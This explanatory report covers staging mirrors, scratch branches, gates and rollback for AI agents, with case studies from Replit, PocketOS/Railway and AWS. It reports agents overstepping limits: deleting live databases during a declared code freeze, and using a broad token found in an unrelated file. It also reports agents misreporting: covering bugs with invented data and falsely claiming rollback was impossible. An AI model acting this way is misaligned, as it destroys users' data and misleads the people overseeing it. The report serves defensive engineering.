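# Staging an AI agent's changes before production: how test branches, mirrors and release channels limit damage

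## How staging and promotion work

Staging means trying a change on a copy of a system before the change reaches the people who depend on that system. Promotion moves the change a step closer to them. Software teams have long used staging and promotion to protect themselves from their own mistakes, and some now apply both to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or calling other services. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian government issued with international partners, describes such systems as able to plan and act without human intervention. An agent with access to a company's price list can therefore change every price on it before anyone looks.

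Production is the live system that real users and real data depend on. The canonical version is the copy of code, data or text that everyone treats as the true one, such as the main line of a program's source code or a booking site's table of current prices. An agent that works in stages first makes its changes outside the canonical version, for example in a scratch branch or a staging mirror. A scratch branch is a separate line of changes that starts from the canonical version and that anyone can discard without affecting it. A staging mirror is a separate environment that resembles production and exists for trying changes first. A gate is a check that a change must pass before promotion, such as a test, a human approval or a waiting period. Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system.

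### Where the practice comes from

Scratch branches come from version control, the software that programmers use to keep every saved state of a project. In older tools, creating a branch meant copying all the project's files into a second directory, which could take minutes. Git, a newer tool, made branching fast by treating a branch as a movable pointer to a saved snapshot of the project. Creating one means writing 41 bytes to a file, according to Git's *Branches in a Nutshell*. Developers can therefore open a branch for a single task and delete it the same day. Git's *Branching Workflows* describes projects that also keep several permanent branches at different levels of stability, where work moves to a more stable branch once it has passed its tests.

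The files in a branch do not show how a program behaves when it runs, so teams built separate test environments, at first largely by hand. Continuous Delivery's *Patterns* describes projects at the software consultancy ThoughtWorks where a new version took weeks to reach a full test environment and the first release to production took a whole weekend. By 2005 the team had scripted the process and cut it to under an hour. The result was the deployment pipeline, which Farley's *The Deployment Pipeline* (2007) presented as an extension of the existing practice of testing code whenever someone saved it to version control. Every saved change triggers an automatic build and a few minutes of tests. A version that passes goes on to longer tests, and from there people can send it to staging and then production. The pipeline builds the package only once, so customers receive the same package that was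 tested.

Software distributors added the release channel, a stream of versions for users who choose to accept a given level of risk. Semaphore's *What Is Canary Deployment?* cites open-source projects that use odd and even version numbers to separate unstable from stable releases, and the early browser builds that Mozilla and Google offer. In a gradual rollout, the operator decides who takes the risk, releasing a change to a small share of users or machines and widening the release only if measurements stay normal.

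### One change, from copy to customers

A hypothetical travel company sells hotel rooms in a city that has just raised its tourist tax from 5% to 7%. Its booking system lists 2,000 prices that include the old tax, and staff ask an agent to correct them. The agent could change prices in another city with the same name, add the new tax on top of the old one, or delete a row it failed to read. Staff could also have given it the wrong rate.

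The agent starts on a scratch branch of the price data. If it deletes the whole table there, the company loses only some time. The branch doesn't catch mistakes, though, and a room taxed twice looks the same there as in production. It also goes out of date. If a manager changes fifty prices in production that afternoon, a careless merge will overwrite them. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) work with agents at an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory. Their paper, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, describes the same problem in records that several agents share. It recommends that each update identify the version it started from, so that the system can reject or re-examine an update that conflicts with newer work.

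Next, a program compares the branch with the canonical version and lists every difference. The list shows if a row was deleted, or if 2,300 rooms changed where everyone expected 2,000. It doesn't show a room that the agent overlooked, because that room is the same in both versions. It also doesn't show effects on other programs. For example, if the company calculates its partners' commissions from the listed price, the list won't include the resulting changes to those commissions.

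Tests then run in the staging mirror, and one might require that no price rise by more than 3%. The correct change raises a price by just under 2%, while the double tax raises it by 7%, so this test catches the double tax. It misses a mistake in the request itself, such as a tax rate of 6% where the legal rate is 7%, and so will any other test whose writer took the rate from that request. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes deciding what counts as correct as an especially acute problem with agents, because many different results may be acceptable. It adds that an agent can fail silently where an ordinary program would stop with an error. Prices are easy to test because each room has one correct price. If the agent had rewritten the hotel descriptions instead, tests could have checked far less.

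The payment step is harder to test. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on gradual release, warns that artificial traffic on a billing system can charge real customers. The company can stop its trial bookings before payment, but then they won't reveal faults in that step.

A pricing manager now approves or refuses the change. This is the first point at which someone who knows the city could notice that the rate itself is wrong. But few managers will read 2,000 lines. Most will look at a sample and a summary, and if the agent wrote the summary, the manager is approving the agent's account of its own work. Du and colleagues insist that an agent's narrative can neither authorize an action nor certify that the action is complete. They also want each approval to name the specific target and change, with another check just before execution. Otherwise, the agent could keep editing after the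 manager signs off. Continuous Delivery recommends small batches, partly because a small change is easier to trace when something breaks. Twenty batches of a hundred prices would also be easier to read, but they would need twenty approvals.

After approval, 1% of customers see the new prices. Google calls this canarying, a partial, time-limited release that engineers evaluate against the rest of the service. It catches faults that appear only in real use, such as an old version of the phone app that crashes on the new prices. It doesn't test rooms that nobody tries to book during the trial. It is also poor at finding a price that is slightly too low. Google recommends watching a few measures of what users experience, such as failed requests and slow responses, but an underpriced room affects neither and may even increase bookings. Because the two groups of customers share one stock of rooms,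 a rush on cheap rooms in the small group can also change what the large group finds, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Finally, everyone sees the new prices, and rare cases turn up, such as a corporate client invoiced once a month. If the prices are wrong, the company can restore the old table in minutes, but this doesn't correct bookings that customers have already paid for. Those need a refund or some other compensating action.

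### Four questions to ask of any pathway

This pathway protects the company only under conditions that the example took for granted. Four questions bring them out, each worded so that "yes" is the safe answer:

1. Is the copy cut off from production, so that actions on the copy cannot reach it?
2. Does the copy resemble production closely enough for a test to mean anything?
3. Is the pathway the only route to production?
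4. Can someone reverse a promoted change?

None of these practices is specific to AI. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a corresponding measure for each.

NIST asks that the copy be separated from production strongly enough that test activity cannot affect operations and live information does not accidentally enter the test environment. The two may share hardware if the logical barrier between them is strong enough. An ordinary setup mistake can break this separation. Suppose someone sets up the staging mirror by copying production's settings, including the credential for the live payment service. The agent then tries out a refund in what everyone believes is a test, and real money moves. The approval and the 1% trial come later in the pathway, so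 they cannot stop this refund, however strict they are.

Even a perfectly isolated copy can be useless for testing if it differs too much from production. *Dev/prod parity*, part of the Twelve-Factor App's guidelines for building web applications, describes developers who use a lightweight database on their own machines and a more robust one in production. Small incompatibilities between the two then make code fail in production after it has passed every test. The guidelines recommend running the same type and version of each supporting service everywhere. Usage can still differ when the software is identical. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that no recorded traffic fully matches live traffic, and that a version that handled yesterday's use may not handle today's. A poor match also weakens the other safeguards, because the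 manager who approves the change is relying on a test result that carries little information.

There is also a trade-off between the first two questions. The most faithful mirror would hold real customer records and connect to the real payment service, but each of these would give a test a way to do real harm. NIST asks only that test configurations mirror operational ones "to the extent practicable".

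The third question concerns permissions. NIST recommends that organisations limit who can change production and block changes until the designated approvals arrive. The Queue Server, a program at the Argonne facility, illustrates the limits of such a block. It runs instrument operations one at a time, so if an agent tries to move a motor through it during a scan, it refuses the command. But Du and colleagues acknowledge that the server can refuse only the commands that pass through it. It cannot stop a second program that controls the hardware directly, or an operator who moves the motor by hand. For the same reason, they think approvals should bind every script, notebook or second agent that can touch the same resource. If the travel company's agent also holds an administrator's password for the live database, it can bypass the branch, tests and approval, even if it has never done so.

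The first and third questions overlap, since a leak from the copy is a second route to production, but they are separate because the repairs differ. The first requires work on the test environment, its network connections and the credentials stored in it. The third requires a review of everyone and everything that can write to the live system, including agents that have never used the copy.

Reversing a change depends on preparation. NIST asks organisations to keep earlier versions of a system's configuration for this purpose. Some operators go further and keep two complete instances running, which engineers call blue/green deployment. They install the new version on the idle instance and switch traffic to it, and they can go back by switching the traffic again. Google notes that this takes twice the resources. Data is harder to reverse because it keeps changing after the promotion. If the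 travel company can restore only its whole database, going back to Monday's prices also erases every booking since Monday. Whether a change can be reversed matters even when the first three answers are "yes", because tests do not cover every situation and some defects will get through. A company that cannot go back has to find and repair the fault while customers keep running into it.

### Making failures rarer and making them smaller

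Tests and approvals in a pathway make it less likely that a wrong price goes live, while the scratch branch, the 1% trial and the rollback limit the harm a wrong price can do. An agent may make just as many mistakes on a branch as on the live table, but they do less harm there.

How to divide effort between preventing failures and limiting their damage is partly a matter of judgement. Continuous Delivery argues that failures are inevitable, so teams should not put all their effort into prevention but also think about how to restore service quickly. This view makes sense because prevention depends on foresight. The 3% test caught the double tax because someone had thought to limit price rises. A small trial group limits the damage even from mistakes that nobody imagined.

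Limits have weaknesses, too. A rollback does nothing until somebody notices the problem, and the underpriced room shows how long that could take. Some harms are also serious at any scale. Google says its estimate of what a small trial saves excludes incidents such as data leaks. If the trial version of the booking site exposes passport numbers, restoring the old version does not undo the exposure, even if it affected only 1% of customers. Limits suit mistakes such as a wrong price, because the company can correct the price and pay people back. For an agent that could publish passport numbers or delete the only record of who has booked what, the checks before promotion matter much more, and the safest course may be to withhold the credential altogether.

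## Replit: separating development data from live data

Replit is a coding platform where people describe an app in ordinary language and an AI agent builds it. In July 2025, its agent deleted a customer's live data. Until then, a Replit app had a single database, which served both the agent's experiments and the app's real users. Replit now gives each app separate development and live databases, and lets the agent write only to the development one. This prevents the agent from changing live data directly, but some kinds of damage can still reach the live app through changes the user approves.

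### The deletion in July 2025

Investor Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. In July 2025 he spent more than 100 hours building an app for that community on Replit. He was enthusiastic at first. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he ran up $607.70 in extra charges within days and wrote that he wasn't even mad. The app's database eventually held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

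On 17 or 18 July (reports differ by a day), Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. The agent deleted the live database during the freeze. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven warnings in capital letters against making changes. The Register reports his remark about eleven warnings alongside his complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people, so some of them may have concerned invented data.

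Fortune reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at empty query results and run commands without permission. A model produces such explanations after the event, so they are weak evidence of why it ran the commands. The deletion is better established, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged it and called it unacceptable.

The agent also told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but on 19 July he wrote that the rollback had worked. Fortune says Lemkin recovered the data manually, while HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners With Read-Only Mode* credits Replit with the recovery. Two months earlier, Replit had launched a way to restore code and data together. Soto's *Replit App History* (2025) describes how this feature used database branches, which start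 from a saved point in time without copying all the data. Masad said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

SaaStr says the false statement nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin was relying on the agent to tell him whether he could use the backup, and a backup doesn't help if nobody tries to use it. He later told Fortune he would now challenge such a statement. An owner who can see the list of saved versions directly doesn't have to rely on the agent's answer.

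### Why the freeze did not hold

Lemkin's freeze consisted only of chat messages, which the model processed with the rest of the conversation. No mechanism checked whether a freeze was in force before the model's commands reached the database. The agent had direct access to the live data during development sessions, so the database carried out the deletion as it would have for Lemkin himself.

If the database enforces read-only access for the agent's account, it rejects a delete command with an error, even if the agent lost track of its instructions, misread them or thought the command was harmless. Lemkin found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test, a small automatic check of the code, without deleting a database. An agent under a freeze on "changes" could therefore run a test it thought was harmless and wipe a table.

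Lemkin tried another code freeze on 20 July. He posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one, and by his account the agent broke the freeze seconds later. An instruction does not limit the damage once an agent disregards it, though instructions may still reduce the number of bad commands and can convey preferences that permissions can't, such as which of two page layouts to keep. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that software development should never rely on AI guardrails alone.

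SaaStr calls the shared database the biggest issue and admits that its team never imagined the preview and development databases were the same. The workspace contained live data even though it looked like a copy.

Masad promised to separate the databases and to add a planning mode, in which users could discuss ideas with the agent without risking their code. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. A freeze has to hold in every mode, but planning mode restrains the agent only while the user stays in it. The database separation went into beta within days. During the beta, developers had to move changes to production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

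### How the two databases work now

Replit's *Development and production databases* describes the current arrangement, in which every app starts with a development database where the agent can create and change tables. The app's code finds its database through a setting named `DATABASE_URL`, which contains the address and password. This setting points to the development database in the workspace and in the agent's sessions, and to a separate production database in the published app. The same code can therefore run in both places, and the agent doesn't need the production password to do its work.

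For most apps, the agent can also read live data through a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date, which helps when a fault appears only with real records. The agent can't change or delete live data through this copy, but it can see customers' details. The user can still edit production data by hand after switching on editing.

To publish a new version, Replit compares the structure of the two databases (their tables, columns and rules) and works out what changes would make production match development. It doesn't carry over later changes to the rows, so if the agent empties a development table, the live table keeps its records. A tool called drizzle-kit, not the agent, generates the commands for the structural changes from the differences between the two databases' structures. Thom calls this approach deterministic in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations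 on Replit*.

Replit then flags any change that could remove data. The user can try the app in a preview, which is a temporary, isolated copy of production with the changes applied. Replit applies the changes to production only after the user approves them, whether or not they opened the preview.

Replit's *After you publish* lists the remaining steps. Replit scans the app for security problems, builds it, prepares the new version beside the old one and switches the app's web address over. This usually takes a minute or two. Visitors get the new version the next time they load the app, and the listed steps don't include testing it on a small share of visitors first.

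Replit has promoted its service to people with no coding skills, so the person approving a change may not know what it means to drop a column. But they can see that a customer's address has vanished from a page. For them, the preview is probably a better check than the list of structural changes, if they open it and look at the right page.

### A renamed column, from the agent's edit to the live table

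A hypothetical small hotel runs its booking app on Replit. The live `guests` table holds records for 4,000 people, with their phone numbers in a column named `phone`. The development table has the same columns but only twelve invented guests. The owner asks the agent to let guests enter a landline as well as a mobile number.

The agent renames `phone` to `mobile` in the development database, adds a column named `landline` and updates the code to match. Renaming a column doesn't change its contents, so the twelve invented numbers are still there. The owner tries the app in the workspace and everything looks right.

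The owner then selects Publish. Production has `phone`, while development has `mobile` and `landline`. The comparison covers only these two structures, not the commands that produced them, so the result would be the same if the agent had deleted `phone` and created two unrelated columns. According to project notes from Sadie, one of Drizzle's update commands resolves this ambiguity by dropping the old column along with its data. Replit asks the user during publishing whether the change is a rename.

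If the owner confirms the rename, the live `phone` column becomes `mobile` and keeps its 4,000 numbers. Replit warns that the data is lost otherwise, since `phone` disappears and `mobile` starts empty. The table still has 4,000 rows and the app may run without an error, so counting guests or checking that the site is up would not reveal the loss. Testing in the workspace could not reveal it either, because the column was actually renamed there, which kept the twelve invented guests' numbers. The preview starts from production's data, so opening a single guest's record there would show that the number is missing.

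Suppose the receptionist notices the blanks the next morning. The owner can restore the live database to the second before the update, but that erases the night's bookings. The restored table has a `phone` column again, so the owner must also roll back the code and publish the older version. The owner can instead look up the old numbers in the database's history and copy them back, which keeps the bookings but would be slow for 4,000 guests.

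Even a confirmed rename can cause trouble while it is happening, because old code looks for `phone` and new code for `mobile`. The database company PlanetScale, in *Deploy requests now alert on potential unwanted changes*, says changing the app and the database at exactly the same time is highly risky, if not impossible. It recommends adding the new column, writing to both columns, copying the old values across and moving the app to the new column before dropping the old one, with a separate deployment for each step. Replit instead warns that it may stop the app briefly while it changes the database.

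### What still reaches production

The agent can't alter the live database's structure directly, but the structure it leaves in development, including any deleted tables and changed data types, becomes the proposal for production. In a forum discussion, *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production*, an experienced database user wanted to turn a free-text column into one with a fixed set of values. The user saw no way to convert the existing entries in step with the new code, and expected publishing to break them. That complaint dates from the beta period, but Replit still lists data type changes among those that need care, since some existing values may not convert.

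Replit's proposed database changes can also be wrong when the agent has made no mistake. *I need a manual refresh/clear from Replit engineer* reports that Replit proposed dropping a column from three live tables, although the column still existed in development. The column held keys that stop the app from processing the same transaction twice. The user suspected that Replit was comparing against an outdated record of the structure. The review step let the user see the proposed deletion, but nine days after writing to support, the user was still waiting for a fix.

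Code written by the agent can also change live data after the user publishes it, because an app such as a booking system has to write to its production database. If the code includes a routine that deletes old guests at start-up, the published app will run that routine with the production database's password. One participant in the *Support for moving and updating databases between dev and production* discussion deliberately uses a script to update the live tables when the published app starts. Replit's security scan looks for problems such as unsafe dependencies and exposed passwords, but a routine that deletes the wrong guests may contain neither. The user might catch the routine in a preview by noticing that records are missing.

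Replit says that publishing does not copy functions, procedures, triggers or grants from the development database to the live one. A trigger is an action that the database performs automatically when data changes, and a grant gives an account permission to do something. Suppose the agent adds a trigger in development that records every cancelled booking, and it works when the owner tests it there. After publication, cancellations go unrecorded because the live database doesn't have the trigger.

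The two databases also run on different systems. Replit's *Production Databases* explains that an outside company, Neon, hosts production databases, while Replit has hosted new development databases itself since December 2025. The two differ in storage limits and in how apps connect to them. In *Can't Deployments*, a user traced failed updates to a mapping extension that was on version 3.3 in development and 3.5 in production. The mismatch blocked the update before it went live, which is inconvenient but safer than discovering a difference afterwards.

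A more serious gap involves databases outside the managed pair. Replit says its Database tool shows only the databases Replit manages, but an app may store its data with another service, such as Supabase, and keep the connection password in the workspace's Secrets. Code that the agent runs in the workspace could use that password to change live data. The deletion at the software company PocketOS also involved a password or token that gave access to production.

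*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it in July 2026. Backups recovered only part of the data, and Antipov draws a lesson about unrestricted permissions. Names don't reliably show which system is live. In Replit's workspace, a setting can read `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` while the app is using the development database, because the setting describes Replit's platform, not the app.

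Recovery also differs between the two databases. The agent saves checkpoints as it works, and a user can return to one with a click. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says this rolls back the development database only if the user chooses to include it, but *Data recovery* says the development database is rolled back with the code. Both say that an ordinary rollback does not restore the production database.

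Replit keeps a continuous history of the production database, for seven days by default, and the user can restore the database to any second in that period. Users can shorten the window to six hours or turn it off, and some plans allow 28 days. After a restore, the user can go further back but not forward again, so choosing too early a time can destroy good data. If nobody notices an error until the window has passed, daily backups may reach back far enough, but only on some plans and only if the owner has turned them on.

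### Forked apps that shared one database

Replit lets users fork an app, which means starting a new project from a copy of it. Under the older arrangement, the fork also copied the original's `DATABASE_URL`, so both apps read and wrote the same data, even though they had separate code and could have different owners. If the agent deleted a table while working on the fork, the original app lost it too.

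The fork had its own copy of the code but could still share a database with the original app, so checking the files alone could not show whether experiments in the fork were safe. Replit's *Shared database migration* tells users to compare the two apps' database addresses. Replit notes that under the current system, two projects can show the same development address and still have separate databases, because the address has meaning only inside each project.

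Replit shut down the old shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data. It had warned owners to move their apps before then or risk downtime and permanent data loss. Moving was also risky, because copying development data into production overwrites whatever production already holds. Replit took days to create separate databases for new apps but much longer to separate the old ones, and the newer design did not protect an older app until its owner moved it.

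### Evidence on whether losses fell

Replit does not appear to have published figures comparing data losses before and after the redesign. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Lemkin kept using Replit after what he called "mega improvements". That is one customer's opinion, formed within days of the changes. SaaStr argues that separate databases would have prevented the deletion. This is convincing for the commands the agent ran, since an account without write access could not have carried them out.

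The forum posts show which failures can happen but not how often, because people whose updates went smoothly have little reason to write. In *Anyone else having trouble with their Database in Replit?*, a user says they reverted after the agent deleted many rows while trying to fix a problem. The mistake was repairable because the app was not yet live, but for the same reason it would not have harmed customers under the old design either.

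A useful measure would be how often owners have to restore production data, broken down by whether the cause was a direct command from the agent, a published change or the owner's own edit. If the permissions work as Replit describes, direct commands should cause almost no losses in the databases Replit manages. Losses from published changes could rise, because the agent's structural edits now reach live data through publishing.

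## PocketOS and AWS: when an agent's credentials reach production

Replit's separate databases protect live data as long as the agent has no password for the production one. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, also had a separate staging environment. But in April 2026, an agent working in staging found a credential that also worked in production and used it to delete the company's live database. Four months earlier, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had gone down while engineers were using an agent. Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions.

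### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts apps and databases. The live database was on a volume, a disk that Railway attaches to a running service. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an agent doing a routine task in staging. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume. To do this, it needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane writes that the company did not know it could also delete volumes. The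 agent sent a single command, and Railway deleted the production volume, which by Crane's account took nine seconds.

Both Crane and Railway have published the command. It identifies the volume only by an ID, a string of letters and digits, and doesn't mention staging or production, so even an engineer watching the agent work could have missed the danger.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Like the explanation from Replit's agent, this reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The agent also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. That instruction didn't stop it, just as Lemkin's code freeze didn't stop Replit's agent, and Crane concludes that tokens and APIs have to enforce such rules.

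The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them.

More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

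### Where the founder and Railway differ

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. The two accounts differ on the token and the backups.

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything, and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's *Public API* documentation describes these levels of access:

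| Level | What it reaches | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner can access, in every workspace | Personal scripts and local development |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Automation that a team shares |
| Project token | One environment in one project | Deploying and running a particular service |
| OAuth | Whatever the user grants on a consent screen | Outside apps that act for the user |

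PocketOS's token was an account token. A project token for staging would have prevented the deletion, because it doesn't work in production. But PocketOS needed a token for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, the narrowest token that would work was a project token for production. That token could probably have deleted the same volume, because project tokens limit which environment a command can act on, but not what it can do there. Crane was wrong that tokens had no limits by environment, but right that PocketOS couldn't create one that only changed domains.

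Crane says Railway stored the backups in the volume they were meant to protect, so they were lost with it. Crane quotes a warning about this from Railway's documentation. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer in case of events like hardware failure. Since the data was recovered, a copy must have survived, but Abdelwahab doesn't specify which one Railway used.

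PocketOS had little reason to count on such a copy. In March 2026, a customer asked for help in a forum thread titled *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*. A Railway employee answered that the company did not keep automatic snapshots or backups of volumes, apart from a 48-hour grace period after a deletion.

### Two routes to the same deletion

Railway introduced the grace period in August 2025, when its *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced that customers could restore a deleted volume with one click within 48 hours. It applied to deletions made through the dashboard, the website where customers manage their projects. The dashboard also collects a user's edits into a list of staged changes, which take effect only when the user presses Deploy. The user can discard any of them before then.

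According to Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, when the list includes deleting a volume, Railway checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the user has set one up. It then schedules the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the project's administrators. If someone cancels the deletion in that time, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data.

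The API had a command, `volumeDelete`, that skipped the review and the wait. Code in Abdelwahab's article shows that the wait was tied to the dashboard's route. The function that handles deletions starts the 48-hour delay only if the request asks for one and includes both a user and the ID of a staged change. Otherwise, it deletes the volume immediately. A safer design would have delayed deletions by default and required a special request to skip the delay.

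Railway's staff knew about the difference before PocketOS lost its data. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), posted eleven days earlier on 13 April 2026, describes a similar loss. A database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one with `volumeDelete`, but picked the one that held production data. A Railway employee replied that the API deletes immediately and permanently, as its documentation warned, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The employee offered no way to recover the data. The post doesn't mention an AI agent, so this may have been a human mistake.

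After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its API to match the dashboard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups, and promises to review again how customers choose a token's access. Two weeks later, Railway released a feature that can restore a database to its state at a chosen moment.

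Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through a Railway server built for AI tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets a short-lived token that it doesn't need to save in a file. Abdelwahab says an agent can't "go rogue" there because it has only a fixed set of tools, but that claim is too strong. An agent could still write its own command and use a broad token it finds on the machine, as PocketOS's agent did. For agents that work on a user's own computer, Railway instead recommends its command-line program, which stores a login session on that computer.

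### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, AWS customers in one part of China lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows them what they are spending. GeekWire describes conflicting accounts of the incident. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption. They said engineers had allowed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and that the resulting outage was foreseeable.

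Amazon responded that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It stressed that the interruption was brief and affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. AWS added in a statement to CRN, reported in *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

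The accounts also conflict over a second incident. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in another disruption a few months earlier. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS, but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in the company.

Both sides accept that engineers were using Kiro when Cost Explorer went down and, in effect, that the agent had enough access to interrupt a live service. Amazon's statement doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and the company never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Kiro made that choice.

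The two explanations are compatible, since an agent may have made a poor choice and a faulty role may have let it reach production. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, much as antjanlaban deleted the wrong volume, but an agent may still make such an outage more likely. Railway argues in its changelog of 1 May that a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent calls the next tool. If so, loose permissions that caused little trouble among human engineers become more dangerous when agents use them. Neither company offers figures on how often people and agents make such mistakes with the same access.

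### Amazon's rules after the outage

After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, but didn't explain the procedure in its statement. By default, Kiro asks the engineer using it for permission, so peer review would add someone who didn't set the agent's task. But a colleague who approves access may not see the commands that follow, whereas the reviewer of a pull request (a proposal to merge a change into the main code) can read the change.

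In March 2026, a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site led to a second dispute. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's technology, told staff that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. Amazon may have discussed the rule but never adopted it.

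Amazon also said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. But Fortune (2026) later reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone removed the reference before the meeting.

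Other restrictions depended on which system an engineer was changing. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. The programme added what Amazon's internal documents call "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical areas. NDTV mentions a requirement to document changes before deployment. A rule based on the system being changed is easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted work, because Amazon knows which system a change affects but may not know whether an AI tool suggested it. A rule about AI-written code would not have applied to the engineer who followed the bad advice.

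By November 2026, Amazon had also revised its role guidelines for software engineers. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook for an era when AI writes*, reports that the guidelines now emphasize results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses. This revision may reduce the pressure to hand work to an agent, but it doesn't add a check that a change has to pass.

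### Limits of the defences

PocketOS's staging environment could not contain the agent because the agent could read an account token. Before relying on staging, a company therefore has to find every credential the agent can reach, including those saved for other purposes, and check what each one can do.

Many agent tasks need very little access. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the AWS team that runs Kiro. The agent only reads information in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can put the rest behind a gate. One night the agent diagnosed a fault in under 14 minutes and left the on-call engineer to decide what to do.

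An agent that has to make changes needs write access, which also lets it make mistakes within its job. Making credentials short-lived mainly reduces the risk from forgotten ones. If PocketOS's domain token had expired soon after its creation, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it in that file. But Railway's OAuth access tokens last an hour, so an agent that has just received one has ample time for a nine-second deletion.

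Administrators can also give an agent less access than the person it works for. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) introduced a ceiling on agents' permissions in the company's data platform. An administrator attaches it to a user or a whole account. It applies only while an agent is active, and it can't add to the user's own permissions. For this to work, the platform has to recognize that an agent is acting. Railway's API handled the PocketOS command exactly as it would have handled one from an ordinary script, and a ceiling for agents would have made no difference unless Railway could tell agents from scripts.

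Delayed deletion works even when the credential is too broad, as long as the delay applies to every way of deleting data. With it, PocketOS's interruption that weekend would have ended once someone restored the volume. But someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, and nobody with the same credential should be able to shorten the delay. The code in Abdelwahab's article accepts a signal to delete the volume early, so the protection depends partly on who can send that signal.

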